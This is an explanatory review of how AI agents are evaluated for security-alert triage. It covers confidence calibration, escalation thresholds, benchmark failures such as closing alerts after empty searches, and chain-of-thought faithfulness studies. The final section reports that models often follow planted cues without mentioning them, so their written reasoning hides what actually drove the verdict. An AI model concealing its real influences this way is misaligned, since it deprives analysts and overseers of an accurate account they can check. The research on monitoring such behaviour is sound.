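An LLM can write "confidence: 90%" without any record of how often it has been right. In security tasks, such figures have often been much too high. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) asked three models how likely it was that code they had generated was secure. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was about 0.46 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 to 0.42 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 to 0.26 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Almost all of the error was overconfidence. At a gap of 0.46, a model whose stated confidence averaged 90% would have produced secure code only about 44% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash are now several generations old, so these figures should not be applied to current models.

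*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) measured calibration on threat reports, which describe attackers and their methods. Giving a model a few worked examples before the task worsened its calibration, and the ECE for identifying attack methods rose from 0.13 to 0.19. Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, also tended to worsen calibration. In one test on vulnerability identifiers, the fine-tuned model had an ECE of 0.91 and a Brier score of 0.98, meaning it was almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong. In an extraction test, however, fine-tuning improved calibration for the same kind of identifier. A SOC that adapts a model to its own data therefore needs to measure calibration again.

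*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small enough for an organization to run on its own machines, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right. Calibrating such scores does little to help an analyst tell right answers from wrong ones, because alerts with the same score all receive the same corrected probability.

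Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, may give more informative confidence scores. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in general tests, their stated confidence was more strongly related to whether they were correct than that of other models. It also found that overconfidence varied between question sets and that models did not adjust their confidence enough for difficult tasks. Models tended to round to the nearest 5%, as people do, so the difference between 85% and 90% may mean very little.

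An analyst can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a study of how LLMs extract facts from threat reports, cites evidence that this gives a partial signal, but distinguishes consistency from calibration and from the ability to rank answers. For example, the model in Thurner and colleagues' interviews that mistook nightly backups for data theft could have made the same mistake every time it was asked.

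None of these studies measured confidence in verdicts on SOC alerts, but they give analysts good reason not to treat a stated confidence of 90% as a probability until their SOC has compared such scores with outcomes.

### When to escalate

Once an analyst has a calibrated probability, the decision to escalate depends on the cost of each error. Let C_FP be the cost of escalating harmless activity and C_FN the cost of closing an alert about a real attack. If the probability of an attack is p, escalating has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and closing has one of p × C_FN. Escalation is cheaper when

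p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which is true when p is above the threshold

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, or 0.091. In the earlier example, an analyst should therefore escalate the flagged events with probabilities of 68% and 16%, and close those with a probability of 2%.

Among 100,000 events, the last result means closing 5,090 flagged ones, even though 95 of them are attacks. At the ratio used here, those misses add up to a loss of 950 units, compared with 4,995 for escalating all the flagged events. But the ratio is an assumption, and if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should escalate these events too.

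Severity helps an analyst estimate C_FN. The same 2% probability of an attack might justify closing an alert about a student's laptop and escalating one about a bank's payment server. Splunk's product of impact and confidence resembles the expected loss from closing an alert, p × C_FN. It would be proportional to that loss if the confidence were a calibrated probability and the impact were proportional to C_FN, but detection authors set both by judgment.

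The threshold is also right only if escalation always catches the attack and the SOC has time for every escalation. A team with a backlog would do better to start with the alerts that have the largest expected losses. The rule includes only two actions, but it is often worth running a quick query first, like the configuration check in the failed-login example.

### The UNSW-NB15 simulation

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested this threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic with known attacks. They treated each record in the test data as an alert and trained two classifiers. One was logistic regression, which combines an alert's features in a weighted sum, and the other was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They used Platt scaling for the first and isotonic regression for the second, then compared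 three rules:

- The baseline rule escalates alerts with a raw score of at least 0.5.
- The "misaligned" rule stands for analysts who misuse a raw confidence score, and escalates only at 0.7 or above.
- The "aligned" rule escalates at a calibrated probability of at least 0.091. It also escalates any alert between 0.45 and 0.55, as a precaution in uncertain cases.

They counted a missed attack as 10 and a false alarm as 1.

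| Classifier and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

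The aligned rule reduced the cost to about a sixth of the baseline for logistic regression and a fifteenth for the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that aligning a tool's confidence display with the cost of errors leads to safer triage.

The simulation can't support a conclusion about displays, because no analysts took part. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a future experiment with 40 people, but each "interface" in the simulation is only a cutoff applied by software. They assumed rather than measured the 0.7 cutoff for misaligned users. Even with that assumption, the random forest had a slightly lower cost under the misaligned rule than under its baseline, which contradicts their claim that misaligned confidence makes results worse for both models.

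The precaution of escalating uncertain alerts, those scoring between 0.45 and 0.55, has no effect because the main rule already escalates every alert above 0.091. It could matter only if the threshold were above 0.45, meaning a miss cost less than about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir report the same pattern for cost ratios from 5 to 20, but those ratios give thresholds between 0.048 and 0.167, so the precaution has no effect there either.

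The aligned rule also changes two things at once, calibrating the scores and lowering the cutoff. The comparison doesn't test either change alone, with raw scores at a cutoff of 0.091 or calibrated scores at a cutoff of 0.5, so it can't separate their effects. Much of the improvement probably comes from the lower cutoff, because a rule that escalates far more alerts will miss fewer attacks. Escalating every alert would miss none, at a cost equal to the number of benign records. On any test set with fewer than 43,256 benign records, that would be a lower cost than the aligned rule's for logistic regression.

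In the table, the same range of scores on the same data meant a probable attack from one model and almost certainly harmless activity from the other. The baseline and misaligned rules differ only for alerts with raw scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so subtracting one row from the other gives the counts for those alerts. For logistic regression, 8,797 were attacks and 3,674 were benign, so 71% were attacks. For the random forest, 109 were attacks and 4,353 were benign, so only 2% were attacks.

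### Records of outcomes

A common baseline for scores would require a record of each alert's original score, the version of the tool and the final outcome, kept separately for each tool and type of alert. Some products already keep part of this. For example, Microsoft Sentinel groups the closed incidents for each rule by whether analysts classified them as true or false positives.

The SOC also has to agree on what counts as a hit. Microsoft's categories for Defender for Identity alerts are true positives, benign true positives (such as an authorized penetration test) and false positives. Suppose 100 alerts with a score of 0.7 include 40 attacks, 30 authorized tests and 30 false alarms. The score is perfectly calibrated if authorized tests count as hits, but far too high if only attacks do, because the hit rate is then 40%.

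Closed alerts rarely get a second look, so a SOC could have an analyst reinvestigate a random sample of them without seeing the original scores, which might influence the result. If a sample of n closed alerts contains no attacks, the SOC can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 3/n of all closed alerts. A sample of 300 with no attacks therefore rules out only rates above 1%, so 10,000 closed alerts could still include 100 missed attacks. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes a sample of about 3,000 with no attacks.

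Severity is harder to check because an attack that analysts stop early leaves no record of the harm it would have done. Written definitions help, but the CVSS research suggests that a SOC should also have several people rate the same cases and then rate them again later.

Few SOCs will see enough real attacks of each type to calibrate every tool from their own records. Pooling records with other organizations would provide more cases, but the resulting probabilities would reflect the average base rate across the pool. Sharing each tool's detection and false alarm rates would be better, because each SOC could combine them with its own base rate using Bayes' rule. Those rates can also vary between organizations. For example, a rule for tunnel traffic will probably produce more false alarms at a university than at a bank that forbids tunnels.

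## Benchmark tests of AI alert investigations

An agent that runs its own searches can fail before it produces a score, by looking in the wrong place or stopping too soon. A working SOC rarely discovers these failures, but researchers running a benchmark already know which alerts belong to an attack. They can count the alerts the agent missed and read its investigation traces to see what it did before closing them.

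### The design of ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH from a public set of recorded computer and network logs, with annotations for each attack event. They replay the logs in their original order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM whose detection rules produce alerts. An alert that matches an annotated event counts as attack-related, and all others count as benign. The AI system receives one alert and has to search the SIEM for any further information. It can look up other alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an address or user name through the security records, count alerts, or look for unusual patterns. It then closes or escalates the alert and writes a justification. The correct label stays hidden until then.

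A test that supplies the evidence can't detect a poor search for it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used 135 alert scenarios and gave the model a suitable evidence file with each one. Recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet clearly outperformed earlier ones in the paper's tests of incident analysis, but an agent in a SOC has to find the right file first.

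The main ALERT-BENCH test has 1,247 alerts from four days on one network, 225 of them attack-related. Tsegai and colleagues gave every alert to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, using five common ways of organizing its reasoning. The counts of closed alerts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Approach | How it reaches a decision | Attacks missed (of 225) | Alerts closed | Share of closed alerts that were attacks |
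|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1,112 | 8.2% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result, up to five | 116 (51.6%) | 1,123 | 10.3% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision | 122 (54.2%) | 1,141 | 10.7% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticizes its own decision and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 1,072 | 10.7% |
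| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, answers its own checking questions and revises | 158 (70.2%) | 1,111 | 14.2% |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more.

The last column shows the share of closed alerts that were attacks, which tells an analyst how risky it is to trust a closure. Closing all 1,247 alerts unread would have given 18.0%, so Direct-Prompt cut the risk by a little more than half. In a real SOC the share would be far lower even if the agent were no better, because attacks are much rarer. Suppose 100 of a million alerts are attacks, which is the 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite, and the agent still misses 40.4% of them. About 40 of nearly a million closed alerts would then be attacks, or one in 25,000. An analyst who reinvestigated 1,000 closed alerts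 would most likely find no mistakes, even though the agent misses two in five attacks.

The five approaches often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attacks, only 26 got past all five and only 32 were caught by all five. A SOC could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them did. In this test, that would have caught 199 attacks but also sent analysts 143 harmless alerts, for a total of 27% of the sample. The disagreement shows that the information needed to catch most of the attacks was available to the agents, so the traces are worth reading to see how they failed to use it.

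### Empty searches

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. Finding no records made almost no difference on benign alerts, because the agents closed nearly all of those anyway.

Across the five approaches, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so an alert closed after only empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as one that nobody had investigated. When at least one search had returned records, about 9% of closed alerts were attacks.

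Comparing Direct-Prompt with ReAct suggests that the empty results contributed to the wrong decisions, although this isn't proven, since an attack that leaves few records may also look less suspicious in other ways. On the 120 attack alerts where both approaches found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct. But ReAct found no records much more often. Its further searches also seem to have made it less suspicious, as it escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty and only 11.9% after two empty results.

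An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The agent may have searched for the wrong name or time, or the system may never have logged the event. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on investigating attacks with language models, includes failures of the second kind, which rewording the search would not have fixed. In one, a file came from a USB drive, but the logs lacked the drive's details. In another, a program copied a file from a shared folder, but the logs had no record of the read operation.

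### Reviews without new evidence

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification let the model reconsider its first decision within the same conversation. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong.

The two reviews erred in different directions. Self-Refine mostly shifted verdicts toward reporting an attack, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reversed correct detections, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new records and reinterpreted the same material.

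An analyst who sees that an agent "double-checked" its verdict should therefore look for a new search in the trace. A review without one is no reason to trust the verdict more, and in this test it was on balance a reason to trust it less.

### Closing on less evidence

Closing an alert ought to require at least as much evidence as escalating it, but four of the five approaches found less evidence before closing alerts than before escalating them. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Across the approaches, the average number of searches before a closure was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation.

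Part of this gap may come from the alerts themselves, because quiet, harmless activity can leave less evidence to find. Still, the decisions least likely to be corrected later were based on the least evidence.

### AIDA's separate roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) in response. It divides the investigation among four components:

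- The Strategist, a language model, chooses the searches. It then has to commit to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with references to the evidence for it.
- The Executor is ordinary software that runs the searches. It records whether each one returned records, returned nothing or failed to run.
- The Adversary, in a separate conversation with the model, looks for evidence against the thesis and for missing evidence that could change it. It sees the thesis and the search results but not the Strategist's private reasoning.
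- The Judge reads the evidence, the thesis and the challenge. It either decides or orders another round of searches and names what to look for.

All of this goes into an append-only ledger, where the components can add entries but can't overwrite old ones, so the earlier thesis stays visible if the verdict changes. The Judge also applies a stricter standard to closing, which requires positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify stopping. Escalating requires concrete evidence of malicious activity.

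In one alert from the test, a user's account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert as harmless.

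The 1,247 alerts included 225 attacks (18.0%), of which AIDA missed seven (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), and 218 of those were attacks. The seven missed attacks made up about 0.7% of the 1,017 alerts it closed. AIDA ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one (4.79 against 2.27). With GPT-4.1, each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

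### Which part of AIDA helped

The challenger and the judge are the most distinctive parts of the design, but they probably didn't produce the fall in missed attacks. With GPT-4.1, the Judge overturned 31 theses, and each time it corrected a false alarm. It never rescued an attack that the Strategist wanted to close. Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, in what is known as an ablation:

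| Roles kept | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system missed the same number of attacks as the Strategist alone and used more than five times as many tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Its measured advantage was fewer false alarms. Only the effect of removing the Judge was statistically significant.

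The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. They describe closing an alert as the riskier decision and state that a lack of supporting events is not evidence of harmlessness. They add that for scanning and reconnaissance, where an attacker surveys a system before breaking in, the alert may contain the only sign of an attack. That advice suits this test well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web server error responses, which the attacker set off during reconnaissance. Tsegai and colleagues refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same network and did not test the instructions separately from the rest of the design.

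Those two rules produced no benign alerts in the sample either. A line of code that escalated every alert from them and closed everything else would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. A high score on this sample is therefore weak evidence of skill at investigating, although nobody could have written that line without knowing the answers, and on a real web server broken links and faulty programs also cause such errors.

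Results from a second scenario, with more varied attacks including password cracking and data theft, are somewhat reassuring. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks, with two false alarms among 337 alerts. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. Both scenarios also come from the same family of recordings.

AIDA's performance depends heavily on the model it uses. On the 300-alert subset, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B had the same counts as GPT-4.1. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B detected 33 of the 54 attacks, and Llama 3.1 8B detected five. An analyst can therefore infer very little about how often a product is right from the fact that it uses a challenger and a judge.

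### When to stop looking

An agent must decide what to search for next and when it has enough evidence to stop. *HESP* tests these decisions separately in 7,272 simulated investigations with five open models. Each investigation begins with the failed-login alert described earlier, nine candidate explanations and ten possible searches. The paper's controller, also called HESP, is ordinary software that can make either decision in place of the model.

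For every search, the controller has a table of how likely each result is under each explanation, counted from practice runs with known causes. It updates the explanations' probabilities by Bayes' rule after each result. To choose the next search, it works out how much uncertainty each one would remove on average:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The controller divides each search's expected gain by its cost and runs the search with the highest ratio. It stops once the leading explanation reaches 80% and a current result supports it. In one investigation, two searches had left three explanations at about 33% each. Reading the administration page's configuration was expected to gain 0.86 bits, and rereading the login log 0.04. Every request from the model, Llama-3.1-8B, had been for the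 login log. The controller read the configuration instead, which raised the correct explanation to 97%.

The table shows how often two small models finished with the right cause and a result that only this cause produces, in 72 investigations per cell:

| Who chooses the searches | Who can stop | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model only | 0% | 8% |
| Controller | Model only | 0% | 93% |
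| Model | Model or controller | 86% | 69% |
| Controller | Model or controller | 92% | 92% |

In an earlier study, Llama-3.1-8B asked for another search in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when one explanation had a probability above 99.9% and no searches remained. Qwen2.5-7B had trouble with both decisions. Two larger Qwen models reached verdicts on their own, but without a running record of the evidence, they labeled 25% and 37% of the incidents that needed action as harmless.

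These results come from one small, nearly deterministic environment that the researchers built, and the models are old. The controller alone, with no language model, finished 92% of cases, so the task may involve little of what language models are good at, such as reading messy logs. The controller also needs a list of possible explanations in advance. If the true cause isn't on the list, ruling out explanations can lead to a confident wrong answer.

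Newer models still have trouble stopping an investigation at the right point. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave models case files from accidents, vehicle defects and server outages and let them request evidence piece by piece. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the test cases, but it closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. A second model rated 91% of its answers as presenting conclusions as established when the evidence only suggested them.

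Bi and colleagues then compared removing the evidence a conclusion depended on with removing the same number of other items. Gemini closed only 7 percentage points fewer cases without the crucial evidence than without the other items. A SOC could run the same test on its own agent by hiding the decisive log entries from some resolved alerts and counting how often the agent still closes them.

### Reassurance from other tools

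Agents also read the output of other security tools, which can be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested the effect of such errors using static analysis, in which software inspects program code without running it. In 16,572 audits, eleven model configurations judged the safety of code from 916 pairs of functions, each containing a vulnerable version and its repaired version. The code stayed the same while the accompanying notes changed. Some notes were true, while others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check existed or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

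The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

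The model's answers fit this explanation. It disputed at least 80% of false alarms but only about 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao told it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect the error when instructed to check. Another model, qwen-plus, showed the opposite pattern, disputing false assurances more often than false alarms.

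Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to be verified raised accuracy by 18 points in the first test, but the gain was small in a repeat on new functions and could have been due to chance. Checking the claims in a separate request, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when it was given false assurances. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not statistically significant. This check compared specific claims with the code, unlike the failed self-reviews in ALERT-BENCH.

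Liu and Gao studied short pieces of C and C++ code with notes they had invented, so the size of the effect may not carry over to alerts. But an agent investigating an alert may also accept assurances such as "no reputation service lists this server" or "the antivirus found nothing" and search no further.

### Reading an investigation trace

The evidence suggests checking the trace of a closed alert for what the agent searched for, what period the searches covered, what they returned, and what the agent never queried. ALERT-BENCH did not include analysts, and Tsegai and colleagues leave open whether reading the ledger would help analysts catch errors.

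AIDA's one missed attack in the second scenario shows why the search terms matter. The alert was for one of many web addresses that an attacker had requested in succession. The Strategist searched for that exact address, which appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this result. A search by the attacker's source address would probably have revealed the other requests. An analyst can spot this kind of failure quickly, because a search that returns only the original alert adds no evidence.

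The time period needs the same attention. The tunnel alert fired at 14:01 UTC. If an agent looked up the lease records for 14:01 local time, it could name the wrong student's laptop and then carry out every later step correctly on the wrong machine. A five-minute window would also miss a program that contacts its controller every six hours.

For each search, the analyst needs to know whether it returned records, found nothing or failed to run. A summary can present all three as "no suspicious activity found". If a search came back empty, the analyst can rerun it for something known to be in the logs, such as the alert itself. If that also returns nothing, the search is faulty or the data are missing. Any record the agent cites is also worth opening, because 22% and 31% of the citations from the two larger Qwen models in the HESP tests were to invalid evidence when the models worked without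 the running record.

The analyst has to identify the checks that the agent failed to make, preferably before reading the verdict. *HESP* describes a real recording in which an alert reported a new scheduled task on a Windows computer. The task's name and folder matched genuine Windows tasks, and a rule based only on the alert's text classified it as harmless. One search showed that a user account had created the task, whereas machine accounts had created the 17 other tasks in the same part of the system. A second search showed that the user had logged in over the network from another computer. An agent that checked only whether the name looked genuine would have missed the attack, even though its trace would have been tidy and accurate.

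Few analysts have time to do this for every closed alert. In ALERT-BENCH, about a fifth of closed alerts were closed after every search came back empty, and these contained 35% of the missed attacks, so they are a sensible place to start. Software can pick them out if the trace distinguishes empty results from failed searches.

An analyst can't answer every question from the logs. For the tunnel alert, asking the device's owner may be the quickest way to find out what the tunnel was for.

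## Whether an AI's written reasoning shows how it reached its verdict

An investigation trace records which searches an agent ran, but it can't show how the agent weighed the results. For that, the analyst has only the reasoning the model writes, which researchers call a chain of thought. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

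### Support and faithfulness

Suppose an AI closes the tunnel alert as benign and writes that no reputation service lists the server, that the device belongs to a student and that students often run tunnels. An analyst can check whether these statements are true and whether they justify closing the alert, but neither check shows whether they led the model to its verdict. The ticket might also contain a colleague's comment, "looks like last week's, probably fine", and without it the model might have answered "uncertain". In that case, the explanation would omit the deciding factor even if every statement in it were true.

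The second question is about faithfulness, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as the extent to which the steps in the text correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt shapes the written text and the text shapes the answer, and unfaithful when something in the prompt changes the answer without going through the text, as the colleague's comment does here.

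Reasoning can accurately show how a model reached its verdict and still be wrong. For example, a model might misread a lease record, base its verdict on the misreading and give that as its reason. A model can also reach a correct verdict, fully supported by the evidence it cites, in a different way from the one its written reasoning describes.

### The hint experiment

Nobody can simply look inside a model and read off the cause of an answer, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it:

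1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors option B.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. They count how many of the reasoning chains in those cases mention the cue.

If 100 answers change when a cue is added, and 40 of the written chains of reasoning mention the cue, the faithfulness rate is 40%. The method needs no access to the model's internals, because if adding the cue changes the answer, the cue is probably the reason. The change could also be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

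Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that cues such as an expert's suggested answer swayed models that never mentioned them, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic then tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarizes their conclusion as being that reading a model's reasoning can flag undesired behavior but can't rule it out. An analyst therefore learns something useful if an AI writes that it relied on a colleague's comment, but the comment may have decided the verdict even if the AI doesn't mention it.

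Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run. Across 10,276 switched answers, the models mentioned the cue 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, but the kind of cue mattered more. Models mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that the model had given the cued answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%. A SOC ticket may contain cues like the last two, such as a senior analyst's opinion or the AI's own earlier verdict.

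A newer replication, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, found that all 30 models tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, followed incorrect cues at least some of the time. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because it no longer regularly saw its recent models misbehave in the ways the tests require. The GPT-5.6 models followed the cues more often than most and rarely mentioned them. However, only a summary of the reasoning is available for the newest closed models, and it may have left out mentions of the cues.

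All 30 models were also less likely to mention a cue when it pointed to the correct answer, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Few questions allowed this comparison, because the model first had to answer incorrectly without the cue. The gap was still 19 points after the replication excluded questions that models got right on a second try without the cue. If the same pattern holds for security alerts, an AI that copies verdicts from old tickets would seldom disclose this when the verdicts are correct.

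The percentages are much less certain than the existence of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his definition of a mention was broader. The later replication couldn't reproduce Anthropic's DeepSeek figures either, and found that the rate depends heavily on which AI model is used to identify mentions in the transcripts. A SOC therefore can't apply a published rate to its own tool.

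### Asking the model what influenced it

An analyst might tell the AI to disclose everything that affected its verdict. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 11 models with cues that always pointed to wrong answers. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the cue in 20.7% of trials. This figure includes trials in which the cue had no effect, so it isn't comparable with Young's rates. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

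Explicitly telling models to look for hints raised the rate at which they reported them to 100%. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, models still reported a hint in 68.2% of trials. In a separate comparison, the instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. A security operations center that added such an instruction could get a list of supposed influences on every alert, with no way to tell which were real.

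Asking a model afterwards what influenced it is not much better than reading its written reasoning. When Mehta asked models whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time in the baseline trials, which he interprets as evidence that they had seen the hints and omitted them. But models readily reported hints that didn't exist, so a yes to a leading question, such as an analyst's "did last week's ticket influence you?", is weak evidence.

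### What reaches the analyst's screen

Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer, and a security product may show only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a cue to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of cases, the working text contained words related to the cue but the answer did not. Both contained such words in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained such words, although 93% of its working texts did.

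The true gap may be smaller, because Young searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", can easily appear in a long text for other reasons. Even so, a SOC has good reason to find out whether its tool keeps the full working text, a summary of it or only the final report.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A reasoning chain can contribute to a model's answer even when it omits a cue that affected that answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though no short text can contain everything that affected an answer. To check whether chains that had failed the hint test contributed to the answers, they replaced each chain with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and about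 60% of the time in one.

They also generated many explanations for the same question. When the cue was presented as a professor's opinion, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the cue was hidden in the formatting, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. This supports the idea that some omissions result from chance or brevity, but it is of limited help to an analyst, who normally gets one explanation per alert.

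METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, offers more encouraging evidence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The paper observes that a model doesn't need to write down a step it can do instantly. If a task is too complex for that, the model has to work through it in writing, so the work should be visible in the text.

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, METR chose mathematics questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts and added clues to the answers. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as solving a second puzzle inside an email. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. A model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to mention the clue in only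 three of those runs.

That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. When METR required models to mention the clue, they regularly failed to, even when the clue was complex. METR illustrates the difference with a model that writes out the right calculation but claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. A reader could follow the arithmetic and still be wrong about where the numbers came from. For an alert, the source of a fact can matter as much as the calculation, because a device owner's name from the portal deserves more trust than one from an old ticket.

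METR also had a second model read the reasoning and judge whether a clue had played a part. It recognized 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one. But the researchers had written the second model's instructions for this one kind of influence, and had used an unnatural prompt to make the tested models rely on the clues. An analyst usually doesn't know which undisclosed influence to look for.

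In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the final answer was then wrong, the model had probably followed the text. The small model Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The errors were numerical in the first set and verbal in the others, but a controlled comparison showed the same pattern. With numerical errors only, the rate rose to 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

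Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks a model mostly ignores its own written reasoning, so someone reading it to catch mistakes learns little. On hard tasks the reasoning does affect the answer, but an error in it can reach the answer before a reader can intervene. They tested three small models, and a version trained for reasoning carried fewer errors from its text into its answer. Their experiment shows whether the text affects the answer, but it can't show whether the text includes everything else that affected it.

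None of these experiments used security alerts, but they suggest that explanations are least informative for routine alerts, which make up most of the closures and which a model can classify from the rule name and a few fields. The reasoning probably reveals more when the model has to combine lease times, login records and device owners, but it can still omit something that influenced a judgment call. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can influence the choices a model makes along the way while every step remains plausible. For the tunnel alert, a model has to weigh how popular tunnels are among students against the fact that BlueAlpha uses them, and a colleague's comment could change how it weighs them without leaving any gap in the logic.

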